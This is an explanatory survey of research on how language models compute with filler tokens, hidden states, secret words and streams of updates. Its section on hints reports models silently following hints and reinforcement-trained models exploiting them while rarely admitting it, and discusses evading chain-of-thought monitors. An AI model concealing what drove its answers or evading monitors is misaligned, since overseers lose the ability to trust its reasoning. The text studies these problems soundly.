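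They also built a task that suits filler. The model gets a list of numbers such as 05, 75, 30 and 22, and has to say whether any three of them add up to zero in each digit, ignoring tens. Here 05, 75 and 30 do, because the digits in each column add up to 10. The model can use one dot to add 05 and 75, which gives 70, and other dots to add the other pairs. The next layer then only has to check whether a third number cancels one of the sums. A list of twelve numbers has 66 pairs, but the model can add them in parallel because no sum depends on another.

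A small four-layer transformer learned this task perfectly with dots. It failed on the longer lists without them, even after five times as many training steps. The model learned to use the dots only if its training also included written solutions that added the pairs independently. It did not learn to use them from solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones, as they do in most human reasoning. Pfau and colleagues noted that commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing from filler.

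Brauer and colleagues found gains in newer models that had received no special training for it:

| Task | Model | No filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a number to one recalled fact | DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 72% |
| Add two recalled facts | DeepSeek V3 | 21% | 24% |
| | Kimi K2 | 27% | 36% |
| Last letter of a described name | DeepSeek V3 | 61% | 70% |
| | Kimi K2 | 69% | 75% |
| Solve a short chain of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31% | 61% |
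| | Kimi K2 | 18% | 36% |

The researchers used the logit lens to see what the models computed at the dots. This method applies a model's final output step to an earlier layer's vectors and reads off the most likely token. When DeepSeek V3 had to add the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, for instance, the first number tended to appear at early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered incorrectly, the two numbers usually appeared but the sum did not.

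They then replaced the cached keys and values at the dots with those from a different question. With 100 dots, the other question's answer rose from about 96th to about 11th in the model's ranking of possible answers, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. The dots therefore hold information that the model uses.

On the equations, the intermediate values appeared at the filler dots in the same order across layers as without filler, but spread over more positions. In a written solution, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. This is what we should expect if filler adds room for computation but not depth. Brauer and colleagues caution that they compared these on only one task, by looking at averaged plots.

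### Could it just be the prompt?

Models are sensitive to the wording and layout of their prompts, so extra text could improve an answer without allowing more useful computation. When repeating a problem helps, the order of the text could be the reason. A model reads from left to right, so the tokens of a list cannot attend to a question that comes after it, but the tokens in a second copy of the list can attend to the question in the first copy.

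Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, tested the effect of repeating the whole prompt on seven models in early 2025. Repetition significantly improved results in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test and never significantly worsened them. The largest gains came on tasks where order matters most. When Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite had to find the 25th name in a list of 50, repetition raised its accuracy from 21% to 97%. Padding the prompt with dots to the same length did not help, which suggests that the gain came from reading the text again. *Asking Again and Again* (2024) found no effect from repeating only the question.

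Leviathan and colleagues included DeepSeek V3 in their tests, yet Brauer and colleagues found that it does benefit from dots. The two studies used different tasks and prompts. Leviathan and colleagues told the models to ignore the dots, while Brauer and colleagues first showed five solved examples that contained dots. So the prompt does seem to influence whether a model uses filler. The type of filler also matters. On the task with one recalled fact, scrambled numbers or letters gave about ten points less than ordered ones.

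Still, prompt sensitivity alone cannot explain why swapping the contents of the dots changes the answer. The evidence suggests that models do extra computation when given filler, at least on the tasks that Brauer and colleagues studied. The rise from 45% to 51% on competition mathematics is harder to interpret, because repeating the problem gives the model both a second reading and extra room to compute.

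### How far ahead the next steps are visible

A model might also work out most of its solution before it starts writing, in which case the chain of thought would add little. In *No Global Plan in Chain-of-Thought*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in the hidden states, the vectors that each layer produces for each token. They trained small networks, called probes, to take a hidden state and predict the next few tokens, the length of the whole chain and the final answer. They did this for twelve tasks and two models, Qwen3-32B and a smaller model that they had trained on those tasks.

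In one task, the models had to decide whether a digit occurs an odd or even number of times in a list, which they did by counting in writing. Until they reached the end of the list, the probe's predictions were no better than chance. After the last digit, the probe gave the right answer a probability of 94% for Qwen3-32B and 97% for the other model. On a task about following connections in a graph, the probe likewise could predict the answer only once the model had written out a complete path.

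The probes predicted the next two tokens fairly well in the smaller model, but their accuracy fell for tokens further ahead. They seemed to predict the length of the chain on the counting task, but that can be inferred from the length of the list. They mostly failed on the graph task, where the chain's length can't be inferred so easily from the input.

On easier questions about common sense and general knowledge, by contrast, the probes could often guess the answer within the first few tokens of the chain. But these guesses were less accurate than the answers the model gave when it had to respond immediately, so Xu and colleagues describe them as a vague gist rather than the result of a plan. They also let the model skip the chain of thought when the probe was confident in its guess. Qwen3-32B could then answer 16% of the common-sense questions directly, and its average accuracy over all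 the tasks hardly changed. It never skipped the chain on the counting task.

A probe could miss a plan if the model stores it in a form the probe can't read. But the results are consistent with the argument about depth. The answer appears near the end of the writing when a task needs many sequential steps, while much of the writing may be unnecessary for other tasks.

### Models trained to reason in hidden states

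Some researchers train models to pass vectors, instead of words, back to the first layer. Unlike filler tokens, these vectors carry information from later layers back to the start, and each can hold much more information than a token. One such method, CODI, trains a single model as both teacher and student. The teacher writes out its reasoning steps, while the student produces a fixed number of vectors and then the answer. Training pushes the student's internal state just before the answer towards the teacher's.

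*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) examines a three-layer CODI model on a simple calculation. The calculation starts with the first input. Each step multiplies the current result by the next input, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 50. With the inputs 4, 6 and 9, the results are 4, 25 and 26.

For two or three steps, the model did form every intermediate result in its vectors. From four steps on, usually only the last one or two were visible, and giving the model up to 20 vectors did not change this. It could still get some answers right because of a property of the number 50. If an input is 10, the starting numbers 3 and 8 both lead to 31, so the model no longer needs to know which of the two it had. Inputs that share a factor with 50 keep erasing information about earlier steps. If the divisor is a prime number such as 41, this never happens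 and every step matters:

| Divisor | Written steps | CODI | No intermediate steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 44% | 26% |
| 48 | 100% | 91% | 46% |
| 41 | 100% | 9% | 5% |

So the additional vectors helped mostly where the model did not need to retain earlier information. This result comes from a very small model trained with one method, and other models or methods may do better. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* reports accuracy close to that of written reasoning on two-hop questions, which are well within the range where CODI also formed its intermediate results.

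### Hints that go unmentioned

If a model can do part of its reasoning without writing it down, its chain of thought may leave out something that affected the answer. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer. Faithfulness matters for safety because many developers hope to detect bad intentions or faulty logic by reading what a model writes.

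Anthropic tested this in 2025 with multiple-choice questions. Its researchers asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, and the researchers checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). When reinforcement learning rewarded the models for exploiting hints, they learned to do so but mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

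Young repeated the experiment with 12 open models and found faithfulness rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's figure, but Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have been a different version, and Young used a looser standard for what counts as a mention. The rates also depend heavily on the judging method, since one method classified 69.7% of all cases as faithful and another 82.6%. Each model answered only once with each hint, so some changes of answer may have had nothing to do with the hint.

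How often models admitted using a hint also depended on the kind of hint. They admitted using an answer key from unauthorised access in 79.4% of cases, but a claim about their own earlier answer in only 35.5%. Many admissions appeared in the chain of thought but not in the final answer. A simple keyword search found that OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its final answers. In Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), models mentioned the hint in neither place in 11.8% of the cases where they followed it.

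Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that this test confuses unfaithful explanations with incomplete ones, since no short text can list everything that influenced an answer. They had three small models produce 128 explanations per question. For the hint about the professor, one model had almost a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, so it could apparently mention the influence but often didn't. The other two stayed below 50%. For hints hidden in formatting or metadata, more attempts hardly raised the chance of a mention. In another test, they replaced the chain of thought with three dots. In many settings, this changed more than 20% of the answers whose chains had not mentioned the hint, so those chains did contribute to the answer.

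The objection is right about what the hint test can establish, but it does little to reassure someone monitoring a model, who usually sees one chain of thought, not sixteen. A more reassuring argument is that these questions are easy to answer without writing. A model can follow a professor's opinion in a single pass without mentioning it, but on a task that requires a long series of steps, it has to put the intermediate results into the text in some form. Brauer and colleagues cite Scott Emmons and others, who found that models struggle to evade monitors on such tasks without significant help. It is uncertain how long this will hold. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of earlier models.

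### What people can report

People also leave things out when they explain their choices. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody named position as a reason, and when asked whether it had affected their choice, nearly everyone said no.

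Nisbett and Wilson also discuss a study that closely resembles the hint experiments. Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung from the ceiling too far apart to reach at once. When they got stuck, he brushed against one of the cords, as if by accident, and set it swinging. People typically then thought of tying a weight to one cord and swinging it towards the other, but fewer than a third said that Maier's hint had helped them. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no direct access to the causes of their behaviour and instead offer a plausible theory about them.

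Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that the accuracy of people's reports depends on what they are asked to report and when. People can accurately report what they are attending to if they think aloud during a task. If an experimenter asks them afterwards why they did something, they may have to guess, particularly if the cause never entered their working memory. The shoppers probably never thought about position, so they had nothing to report. Ericsson and Simon also argued that thinking aloud slows people down but mostly leaves their reasoning unchanged, whereas having to explain their reasoning can change it.

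A chain of thought is more like thinking aloud than explaining one's reasoning afterwards. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes this comparison and notes that the steps a person speaks or a model writes feed back into the reasoning. But a person who stops speaking can usually continue silently and still remember the last result, whereas a model that stops writing cannot continue if the task is long enough.

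The hint experiments, however, test whether a model reports what caused its answer, and people are bad at reporting such causes. It would therefore be unfair to compare a model's 25% with an ideal person who notices every influence. Maier's cord experiment is too different from a multiple-choice test to provide a human figure. A better comparison would be to give people the same questions and hints, ask them to think aloud, and count how often those who switch to the professor's answer mention the professor.

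## Holding a secret word that is not written down

A person asked to think of a number from 1 to 10 can pick one and hold it in working memory without saying it. A language model given the same request will usually reply that it has picked a number. But the number does not appear in the text, and the cache contains only what the text and the weights determine. *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models have chosen a number at all.

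### One question per conversation

Researchers asked 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without revealing it. In each conversation, a reply confirmed the choice, and the model then had to answer one yes-or-no question, such as whether the number was 4. They asked about each number in 200 separate conversations.

Suppose the model picks a number $x$ before it sees the question and then answers honestly. It will say yes to 4 only in the conversations in which it picked 4, so the probability of a yes equals the probability that it picked 4. The same is true of the other nine numbers. Since the model must have picked exactly one of the ten, the probabilities add up to one:

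$$\sum_{i=1}^{10}P(\text{yes}\mid\text{asked about }i)=\sum_{i=1}^{10}P(x=i)=1$$

The sum is still one if the model picks some numbers more often than others. For example, if it always picks 7, it always says yes to 7 and never to any other number.

For 11 of the 17 models, the sum was below 0.05. Seven of them, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, never said yes. (The paper lists −0.005 for another, o1-mini, which must be a misprint because a sum of probabilities can't be negative.) These models either had no number or answered dishonestly. Huang and colleagues think that a model without a number says no because that is the most plausible reply, since most guesses at a number from 1 to 10 are wrong. This can't be the whole explanation, because when they asked one version of GPT-4o to choose between only 1 and 2, it said no to both.

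The sum was close to one for a few models. It was 0.98 for the smallest Llama 3.1 model and 1.085 for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, close enough to one that chance could explain the difference. This GPT-4o answered yes for 7 in 60.5% of conversations, for 6 in 20% and for 8 in 12.5%. People also tend to choose 7, so these answers resemble those of someone who picks a number, usually 7.

However, the conversations were identical up to the question, so the cache was the same apart from rounding differences. The model cannot have held a 7 in some of them and a 6 in others. The variation must have arisen after the question, when the software sampled yes or no. The sum also changed with the range of numbers, from 2.18 for numbers from 1 to 3 to 0.08 for numbers from 1 to 20. An honest player with a number in mind would get a sum of about one whatever the range.

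So this test can show that a model has no number, but it can't confirm that a model has one, because a model that says yes at random a tenth of the time also gets a sum of one. If that model were asked about all ten numbers in a single conversation and kept answering at random, it would say yes exactly once only 39% of the time.

### Longer games

In a second experiment, the model had to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with other objects by volume, length, weight, density or hardness. A trial ended early if no object could fit all the answers, for example if the model said its object was heavier than an elephant and lighter than a cat. GPT-4o contradicted itself after 74.55 questions on average and finished only 13.5% of its 200 trials. GPT-4o mini lasted 41.43 questions on average and never finished a trial.

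The idea behind this test is that someone with an object in mind only has to make one comparison per question, however long the game is. Someone without an object has to check each new answer against all the earlier ones, which gets harder as the game goes on. Huang and colleagues therefore attribute the contradictions mainly to the model having no object in mind.

Their own follow-up makes this doubtful. When they told GPT-4o at every step which object it had, it finished 21% of trials. When they also gave it correct rankings of the objects, it finished 27.5%. Even with the object and the rankings written down, it contradicted itself in almost three quarters of trials, so much of the difficulty must lie in making the comparisons. The rankings did not cover every comparison. A car is in the volume ranking but not the density ranking, so a model whose object was a car still had to decide whether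 a car is denser than ice.

*Multi-Turn Puzzles* (Badola, Simon and colleagues, 2025) used an easier game, with at most 20 questions and a list of 80 to 100 possible words. Gemini 2.0 Pro avoided contradicting itself in 95.5% of games. The paper did not test whether the model was holding a particular word. The model didn't need to, because it could reread its earlier answers and find a word that fitted them.

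The third experiment by Huang and colleagues used a magic trick. The model has to think of four numbers, say 2, 5, 3 and 8, and repeat them to get 2 5 3 8 2 5 3 8. If it moves the first number to the end, it has 5 3 8 2 5 3 8 2. It then moves the first three numbers somewhere into the middle, which leaves a 2 at both ends, and sets the first 2 aside. The remaining steps shuffle and remove numbers so that only the other 2 is left. The last number therefore equals the one set aside, whatever the original four were.

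The model received these instructions one at a time, with prewritten replies confirming each step, and then had to name the two numbers. Across the eleven models that answered directly, the numbers matched in 0% to 26% of trials. A twelfth, GPT-4.1, often refused because nobody had given it any numbers, which seems more accurate than the other models' replies.

These low scores mix two problems, because a model that answers directly has to hold the numbers and also carry out the whole routine in very few steps. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 got a match in all 150 trials, but it may not have held four numbers throughout. It could have made them up after the last question and worked through the routine in its chain of thought. A model can also get a match by twice naming a number it tends to produce. About two thirds of the correct answers from o1-mini and o4-mini were 7.

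### Hangman with copied conversations

In Hangman, the host thinks of a word and shows a blank for each letter, and the player guesses letters. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, describe a game they played in November 2025 with Google's Gemini 3 as host. In the app's summary of its reasoning, the model chose the word GALAXY. When they asked whether the word contained an A, the new summary gave the word as JUNGLE, and the model replied that there was no A.

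The researchers attribute this to chat interfaces, which discard a model's reasoning after each turn. Gemini 3 had picked a word, but by the next turn its context contained only the six blanks, not the word. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.1, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also answered the guess, then admitted when challenged that they had no word.

To measure this, Baldelli and colleagues had a program play against four open reasoning models, two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family and two from Alibaba's Qwen3. After four turns, they copied the conversation several times and continued each copy separately. In one copy, they asked the model to reveal its word. In each of the others, they asked whether its word was the revealed word or one of four others that fitted the pattern so far, testing one word per copy. The model passed if it confirmed the word it had revealed and rejected the rest. It also failed if it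 had given the word away during the game.

They also tested a medical version, in which the model played a patient with an illness of its choice and the program asked yes-or-no questions about symptoms, as a student might. Each condition had 50 runs. The table gives the lowest and highest pass rates among the four models:

| What the model receives at each turn | Hangman | Hidden illness |
|---|---|---|
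| The conversation only | 2–12% | 2–26% |
| The conversation and memories from one of four retrieval systems | 0–14% | 0–50% |
| The conversation and all its earlier hidden reasoning | 82–98% | 16–82% |
| The conversation and a private note that it can choose to rewrite | 12–78% | 14–50% |
| The conversation and a private note that the harness has it rewrite every turn | 76–100% | 18–96% |

With the conversation alone, the smaller GPT-OSS model tended to reject every word, including the one it had revealed in another copy, while the larger one often confirmed several. Making the copies earlier or later in the game made little difference. In these reruns, the larger model scored 8 to 18% with the conversation alone and at least 94% with its reasoning kept. It had scored 82% with its reasoning kept in the main experiment, so a difference of about ten points between two methods may not mean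 much.

After each reply, the harness calls the model again to update the private note, giving it the conversation, its reasoning for that turn and the current note. The harness adds the new version to the next prompt without showing it to the player. One such note contained the word "puzzle", the guessed letters s, r and a, and the player's three remaining lives. The notes were usually shorter than 100 tokens, while the accumulated reasoning was about ten times as long. Some harnesses also keep notes to help a model improve from one task to the next, but this note only has to preserve a decision until the game ends.

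A note is of little use if the model doesn't reliably write the word in it, and the results were worse when the model had to decide for itself whether to update the note. On Hangman, Qwen3-32B passed 12% of runs this way, compared with 92% when the harness made it update the note every turn.

In the medical version, notes did not solve the problem for every model. Qwen3-32B passed only 18% of runs even with the better kind of note, and it often named the illness during the conversation, a mistake that better memory cannot prevent. The larger GPT-OSS model, by contrast, improved from 26% to 96%. Baldelli and colleagues worry that students already practise with models this way and may not notice when the patient's answers don't describe a single illness.

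The four retrieval systems (Mem0, A-Mem, LightMem and MemoryOS) barely helped on Hangman because they stored only information from the visible conversation, which did not include the secret word. In one game, for example, Mem0 recorded that the user wanted to guess the letter "h". A system that also read the hidden reasoning might have done much better, so this result does not show that retrieval is unsuitable for keeping secrets.

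### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Baldelli and colleagues also prove that some agents cannot host such games properly. They call an agent public-only if its reply $y_t$ depends only on the visible conversation so far, $H_{t-1}$, and the player's latest message, $x_t$. The reply may be random, but the agent cannot see earlier reasoning or private notes. For each secret, the rules of the game determine the correct reply to each message.

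According to the theorem, no public-only agent can guarantee both of the following:

- Its replies always match some fixed secret.
- The conversation leaves at least two secrets possible until the rules of the game settle which one it is.

The proof goes roughly like this. Suppose both CAT and CUT fit the conversation so far, and the player guesses A. The agent must say yes if the secret is CAT and no if it is CUT, so its probability of saying yes must be one in the first case and zero in the second. But the visible conversation is the same in both cases, so the probability must also be the same, which is a contradiction.

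This argument considers what the agent would do if its word were CUT, so it assumes that either word could be the secret. That assumption is false for an agent that always plays CAT. At every turn, this agent reads the opening request, works out again that its word is CAT, and answers accordingly. Its replies depend only on the visible conversation and always match CAT, but a player who has seen only "C _ T" still can't tell whether the word is CAT or CUT. The agent therefore meets both conditions, and the theorem as stated is false.

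The agent could even use different words in different games, by applying a fixed rule that turns the exact wording of the opening request into a word. A transformer could do this quite naturally by working out the word at the tokens of the opening request and reusing the cached result at every later turn.

The larger GPT-OSS model revealed "planet" more often than any other word, so it could have passed by deciding on "planet" every time, but it passed only 12% of runs with the conversation alone. The theorem cannot explain that score, since a public-only agent could have done much better. Training did not produce weights that use the method of always deciding on the same word.

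An agent that never chooses a word also escapes the theorem. Before each reply, it looks for words that fit the conversation so far and replies in a way that keeps at least one of them possible. For example, after six blanks and no A, it could still end up with RHYTHM, SYSTEM or JUNGLE. When the game ends, at least one word matches every reply it gave, which is all that the first condition requires. The agent breaks the rule that the host must choose a word at the start, but the player could not tell this from its replies.

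Copying the conversation would often expose this second agent, because the agent might reveal SYSTEM in one copy and confirm RHYTHM in another. The agent that always plays CAT would pass. Games that only test for contradictions, like the one Badola and colleagues used, can't distinguish the two agents.

The proof does work for a narrower kind of commitment. Suppose the agent could have picked either CAT or CUT after exactly the same visible conversation, for example at random, and its later replies have to follow its pick. If we call the pick $S$, being public-only means that

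$$P(y_t\mid H_{t-1},x_t,S=\text{CAT})=P(y_t\mid H_{t-1},x_t,S=\text{CUT})$$

When the player guesses A, the probability of answering yes must be one on the left and zero on the right for the play to be correct. The proof therefore rules out keeping a private choice that the visible text does not determine.

An agent needs this kind of choice if the secret must be safe from someone who knows exactly how the agent works. If the agent always plays CAT, anyone with a copy of it could run it and find the word. The agent also needs this kind of choice if identical openings should lead to different games. Otherwise, a medical student who starts the exercise with the same prompt every time will always see the same illness.

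When the researchers challenged Gemini 3, it proposed printing a hash of its word, a code that is easy to compute from the word but hard to reverse. The player could then check at the end that the word had not changed. But the model couldn't read the word back from the hash, so it would still need a private record to play correctly.

People seem to make and keep private choices easily, but neither study tested people. Huang and colleagues suggest that the number game could distinguish machines from people, which assumes that the shares of people answering yes for each number would add up to about one. That would be fairly easy to check by asking each of 2,000 people about a single number. The Hangman test has no direct human equivalent, because nobody can return a person to their state after the fourth turn and ask a different question. People can also forget a word or change their minds,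 and many hosts write the word on paper.

### What products keep between turns

Even the narrower theorem applies only if the model receives nothing but the visible conversation. Whether it does depends on the interface, and several products have changed since the models in these studies came out.

OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* describes an older setup in which the software discards reasoning from previous turns. OpenAI now offers developers a setting called "all_turns", which puts the available reasoning from earlier turns back into the context of models that support it. OpenAI's guide to GPT-6 Astra lists persisted reasoning among the model's features. Sources differ on which older models support the setting. A developer reports in *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models* that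 GPT-5.4 accepts it and GPT-5.2 does not, while OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models, lists it only for GPT-5.6 and newer.

According to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, Claude Opus 4.5 and all Claude models numbered 4.6 or higher keep the reasoning from earlier turns in their context. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Baldelli and colleagues tested, is one of the older models whose earlier reasoning the software removed. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that developers have to send the reasoning back to Anthropic in encrypted form with each new message. Anthropic's own apps do this for their users.

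A model that keeps its reasoning matches the third row of the table, so it should play Hangman much better than one that matches the first. But it still has to choose a word in its reasoning before the first guess. Anthropic notes that its newer models decide how much to reason and may skip it on easy requests at lower effort settings. A request to start a game of Hangman could well count as easy. GPT-5.1 showed no reasoning when the researchers asked it to play.

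The interface also has to hide the word from the player. Gemini's reasoning summary showed the secret word, GALAXY, before the first guess. Many Claude models return no summary by default, but Anthropic says the reasoning still goes back to the model in later turns.

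## Reporting the latest value after many updates

The secret-word games go wrong when the context lacks something the model needs. A context can also contain too much, because text that used to be true stays there next to the text that replaced it. Psychologists call it proactive interference when older, similar information disrupts a person's recall of newer information. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested language models for the same weakness with streams of updates. Here is a short stream in the same format:

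> fruit: pear; colour: green; fruit: plum; animal: otter; colour: red; fruit: fig; animal: heron; colour: blue; animal: mole

The model has to report the latest value of each key, so the right answers are fig, blue and mole. If the model answers "plum", an old value has interfered.

The full test has 46 keys, and each gets between 3 and 400 different values from its category. The updates are shuffled together, but the same key never appears twice in a row. The prompt lists the keys both before and after the stream. The score is the share of keys for which the model reports the last value.

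The five-cup problem is harder in one respect, because each swap acts on the result of earlier swaps. In this task, each update replaces the old value, so the solver can ignore all but the last mention of each key. A circuit of constant depth can check every mention of a key at once and keep the one that has no later mention. The limit on sequential steps in a forward pass therefore doesn't explain why this task is hard.

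### How accuracy falls

By early May 2025, Wang and Sun had tested about 35 models. Accuracy fell roughly log-linearly, by about the same number of percentage points each time the number of updates doubled. It fell most slowly in the largest models. All but one of the models with 50 to 150 billion weights dropped to about zero accuracy at 400 updates per key.

The project's page, *PI-LLM Attention Benchmark*, gives an example in which GPT-4.1 scores 100% after 2 updates, 82% after 12 and 25% after 400. Its accuracy falls by about 7 points per doubling between 2 and 12 updates and about 11 points per doubling between 12 and 400, so the decline is not a perfectly straight line on a logarithmic scale of updates.

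To compare models, Wang and Sun defined an interference endurance score, which is the area under a model's accuracy curve when the number of updates $u$ is on a logarithmic scale. If $A(u)$ is the accuracy after $u$ updates per key, then

$$\text{IES}\;\propto\;\int_{3}^{400}A(u)\;d(\log u)$$

On this scale, going from 5 to 10 updates counts as much as going from 200 to 400. A model that stays accurate over more updates gets a higher score.

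In a regression on 30 models, size significantly predicted the score (p = 0.005), but the length of the context window did not (p = 0.886). Together they explained only 26% of the variation in scores, so most of it must come from something else, such as training. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, did no better than ordinary models with the same total number of weights, and often did worse.

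### Is it just the length of the text?

More updates also make the input longer, and models often do worse on long inputs. Wang and Sun tried to separate these effects in a second experiment. The stream always had 46 keys, with either 125 or 350 updates per key, and they varied only how many keys the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was almost perfect when it had to report two keys but scored below 5% when it had to report all 46, although the stream was just as long.

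This shows that length alone does not cause the failure. But it does not isolate the effect of the number of old values, because the number of questions changed while each key the model had to report kept as many old values as before. Wang and Sun interpret the result as competition for a limited capacity to resist interference. Another possible explanation is that a model reads a stream differently when it is prompted to track only two keys. A more direct control would keep the number of questions fixed and replace some old values with unrelated text of the same length.

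A third experiment made each value longer by joining several words, as in "PearPlumFig". With 20 updates per key, every model scored below 40% once the values had ten words, and most were near zero at forty. Wang and Sun compare this to people's difficulty remembering longer words. However, the models had to reproduce the whole string exactly. A model that gets each word right 93% of the time would get all forty right only about 5% of the time, so ordinary copying errors may account for much of the drop.

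The order of the updates also affected accuracy. When all the updates for one key came before those for the next, accuracy stayed close to perfect up to some number of updates and then collapsed. According to the dataset's page, *PI-LLM Bench*, most models with fewer than about 600 billion weights failed this version after 50 to 100 updates, in a text of at most 25,000 tokens, which is well within their context windows.

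### Wrong answers and requests to forget

The wrong answers show that old values are at least part of the problem. With few updates, a model that made a mistake usually gave the value just before the last one. With more updates, it also gave much older values. When accuracy was close to zero, many answers came from the first few updates, and others had never appeared in the stream.

Near the end of the stream, Wang and Sun then told the models to forget all previous updates to a key. At 100 updates, this instruction improved accuracy by less than ten percentage points, and made GPT-4.1 mini slightly worse. The errors now clustered around the instruction, since models often gave the value that came just before it. Asking models to pay attention to the following updates, or announcing a new session, also had little effect.

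Another prompt asked models to name the relevant part of the text before answering. They correctly named the end of the stream, but their accuracy did not improve.

The only intervention that helped much was inserting a fake exchange 120 updates before the end. In it, a user asked for the current values, the assistant gave made-up answers, and the user began a new task with the remaining updates. With this reset, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well after 150 updates per key as it normally did after 30 to 45. If the 120 updates are for all keys together, only two or three per key came after the reset, so the earlier updates must still have interfered considerably.

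In *Do LLMs Forget What They Should?*, Qian et al. (2026) built a test of how well models forget on request and found that models with stronger memory were not correspondingly better at forgetting.

### Why old values might compete

A plausible explanation is that old values stay in the cache, like the outdated meeting time. When the model has to report the current fruit, all the fruit updates are good matches, so it has to use position to favour the last one.

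Suppose the last update's match score is higher than that of every other update to the same key by a margin $m$. Ignoring the rest of the text, the share of attention that goes to the last of $N$ updates is

$$\alpha_{\text{last}}=\frac{e^{m}}{e^{m}+N-1}$$

With a margin of 3, the last update gets 87% of the attention when there are 4 updates, 34% when there are 40 and 5% when there are 400. The margin would have to be about 6 for the last of 400 updates to get half the attention. When the number of updates is plotted on a logarithmic scale, this share follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly straight in the middle, which resembles the measured decline.

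This is a conjecture, because Wang and Sun looked only at the models' answers, not their attention. The formula leaves some of their results unexplained. If all old values had the same match score, mistakes would be spread evenly over them, but the mistakes cluster near the last update and later near the first. The formula also can't explain why a model does worse when it has to report more keys.

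The experiments show that the models of early 2025 often failed to use the latest value even when it was in the context and the instructions were clear. Wang and Sun also suggest that transformers inherently have limited resistance to interference, because the performance of every model they tested declined. But models with the same basic design differed enormously, and nothing in the attention formula prevents training from producing a larger margin. The experiments don't show whether a model trained on many such streams of updates would still fail.

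### What people do with old values

In the classic experiments on proactive interference, people learn word pairs such as "table–cloud" and then a new list with the same cues and different partners, such as "table–river". The first list makes it harder to recall the second. Benton Underwood showed in 1957 that people who had learned no earlier lists forgot about a quarter of a new list within a day, while people who had learned many forgot about three quarters.

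Wang and Sun argue that people nevertheless handle updates better because they can detach an outdated value from its cue before storing the new one. They cite a 2009 study in which Klaus Oberauer and Katrin Vockenberg had people remember several letters or patterns at different positions on a screen and replace them up to 20 times. With one exception, recall of the final items did not decline with more replacements. But people were quicker to take in an item when it returned to its earlier position, so its old link to that position had not disappeared completely. Wang and Sun also cite a 2014 study by Sara Festini and Patricia Reuter-Lorenz, in which telling people to forget certain items reduced the interference from them.

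These experiments used far fewer items and updates than the test for models. Wang and Sun write that they compared models with people on the same task, but they do not report the participants, procedure or scores. The dataset's page lists human accuracy as above 99% and refers readers to the paper for the exact numbers, but the paper does not include them.

A figure of 99% is believable if people can look at the text. Someone with a printout could read backwards from the end and tick off each key the first time it appears. With 46 keys in random order, they would have to read on average only about 200 of the 18,400 updates in the longest stream. Someone who heard the stream once would have to remember 46 current values, far more than working memory can hold. A model can also look back at the text, and a careful person who could do so would probably do much better than the models of 2025.

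People and models may also differ in whether old or new information is harder to recall. In *Transformers Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) tested 39 models for both proactive interference and its reverse, retroactive interference, in which new information disrupts the recall of old information. Proactive interference was stronger in every model, but they report that people typically show the opposite pattern. The result for models fits the many wrong answers that Wang and Sun traced to the first few updates.

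### When updates have to be added up

Many real updates change a value instead of replacing it, as when someone pays money into an account. *WMIP* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with short stories about points. In one, Leo starts with 15 points, receives 2 from Carol, then loses 2 and then 3. The model has to output his final total, which is 12. A program generates the stories and calculates the answers, so the researchers could choose any number of updates from 3 to 100.

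Eighteen models attempted 60 problems with three, five or seven updates. Under the main rules, a model had at most 16 tokens and had to answer with a single number, which left little room for written steps. The models answered 31.7% of these problems correctly, compared with 84.9% of questions with a single update. Accuracy fell to 0.8% at 100 updates, and no model solved more than 2 of 20 problems at any length of 50 updates or more.

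When the researchers then allowed 512 tokens and asked for step-by-step reasoning, accuracy on the same 60 problems rose to 88.0%. Twelve of the models, including GPT-5.2 with its reasoning mode off, solved all 60.

| Instructions and scoring | Correct answers out of 1,080 |
|---|---|
| One number only, 16 tokens | 342 |
| The same, but with only the last number counted | 355 |
| The same prompt with 512 tokens, last number counted | 550 |
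| Request for written steps, 512 tokens, last number counted | 950 |

The low score under the main rules is partly due to the token limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got none of the 60 problems right because it ran out of tokens on every one. With 512 tokens, it solved them all, even without being asked to write out its steps. But running out of tokens can't explain all the failures, because at 100 updates, 326 of the 360 responses gave one wrong number, sometimes with other text around it.

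Adding up points does not require sequential work either, because Leo's final total does not depend on the order of his gains and losses. Constant-depth circuits with majority gates can add long lists of numbers. So, as with the latest fruit, what the models learned to do in one pass explains the failures better than the theorem about the five cups does.

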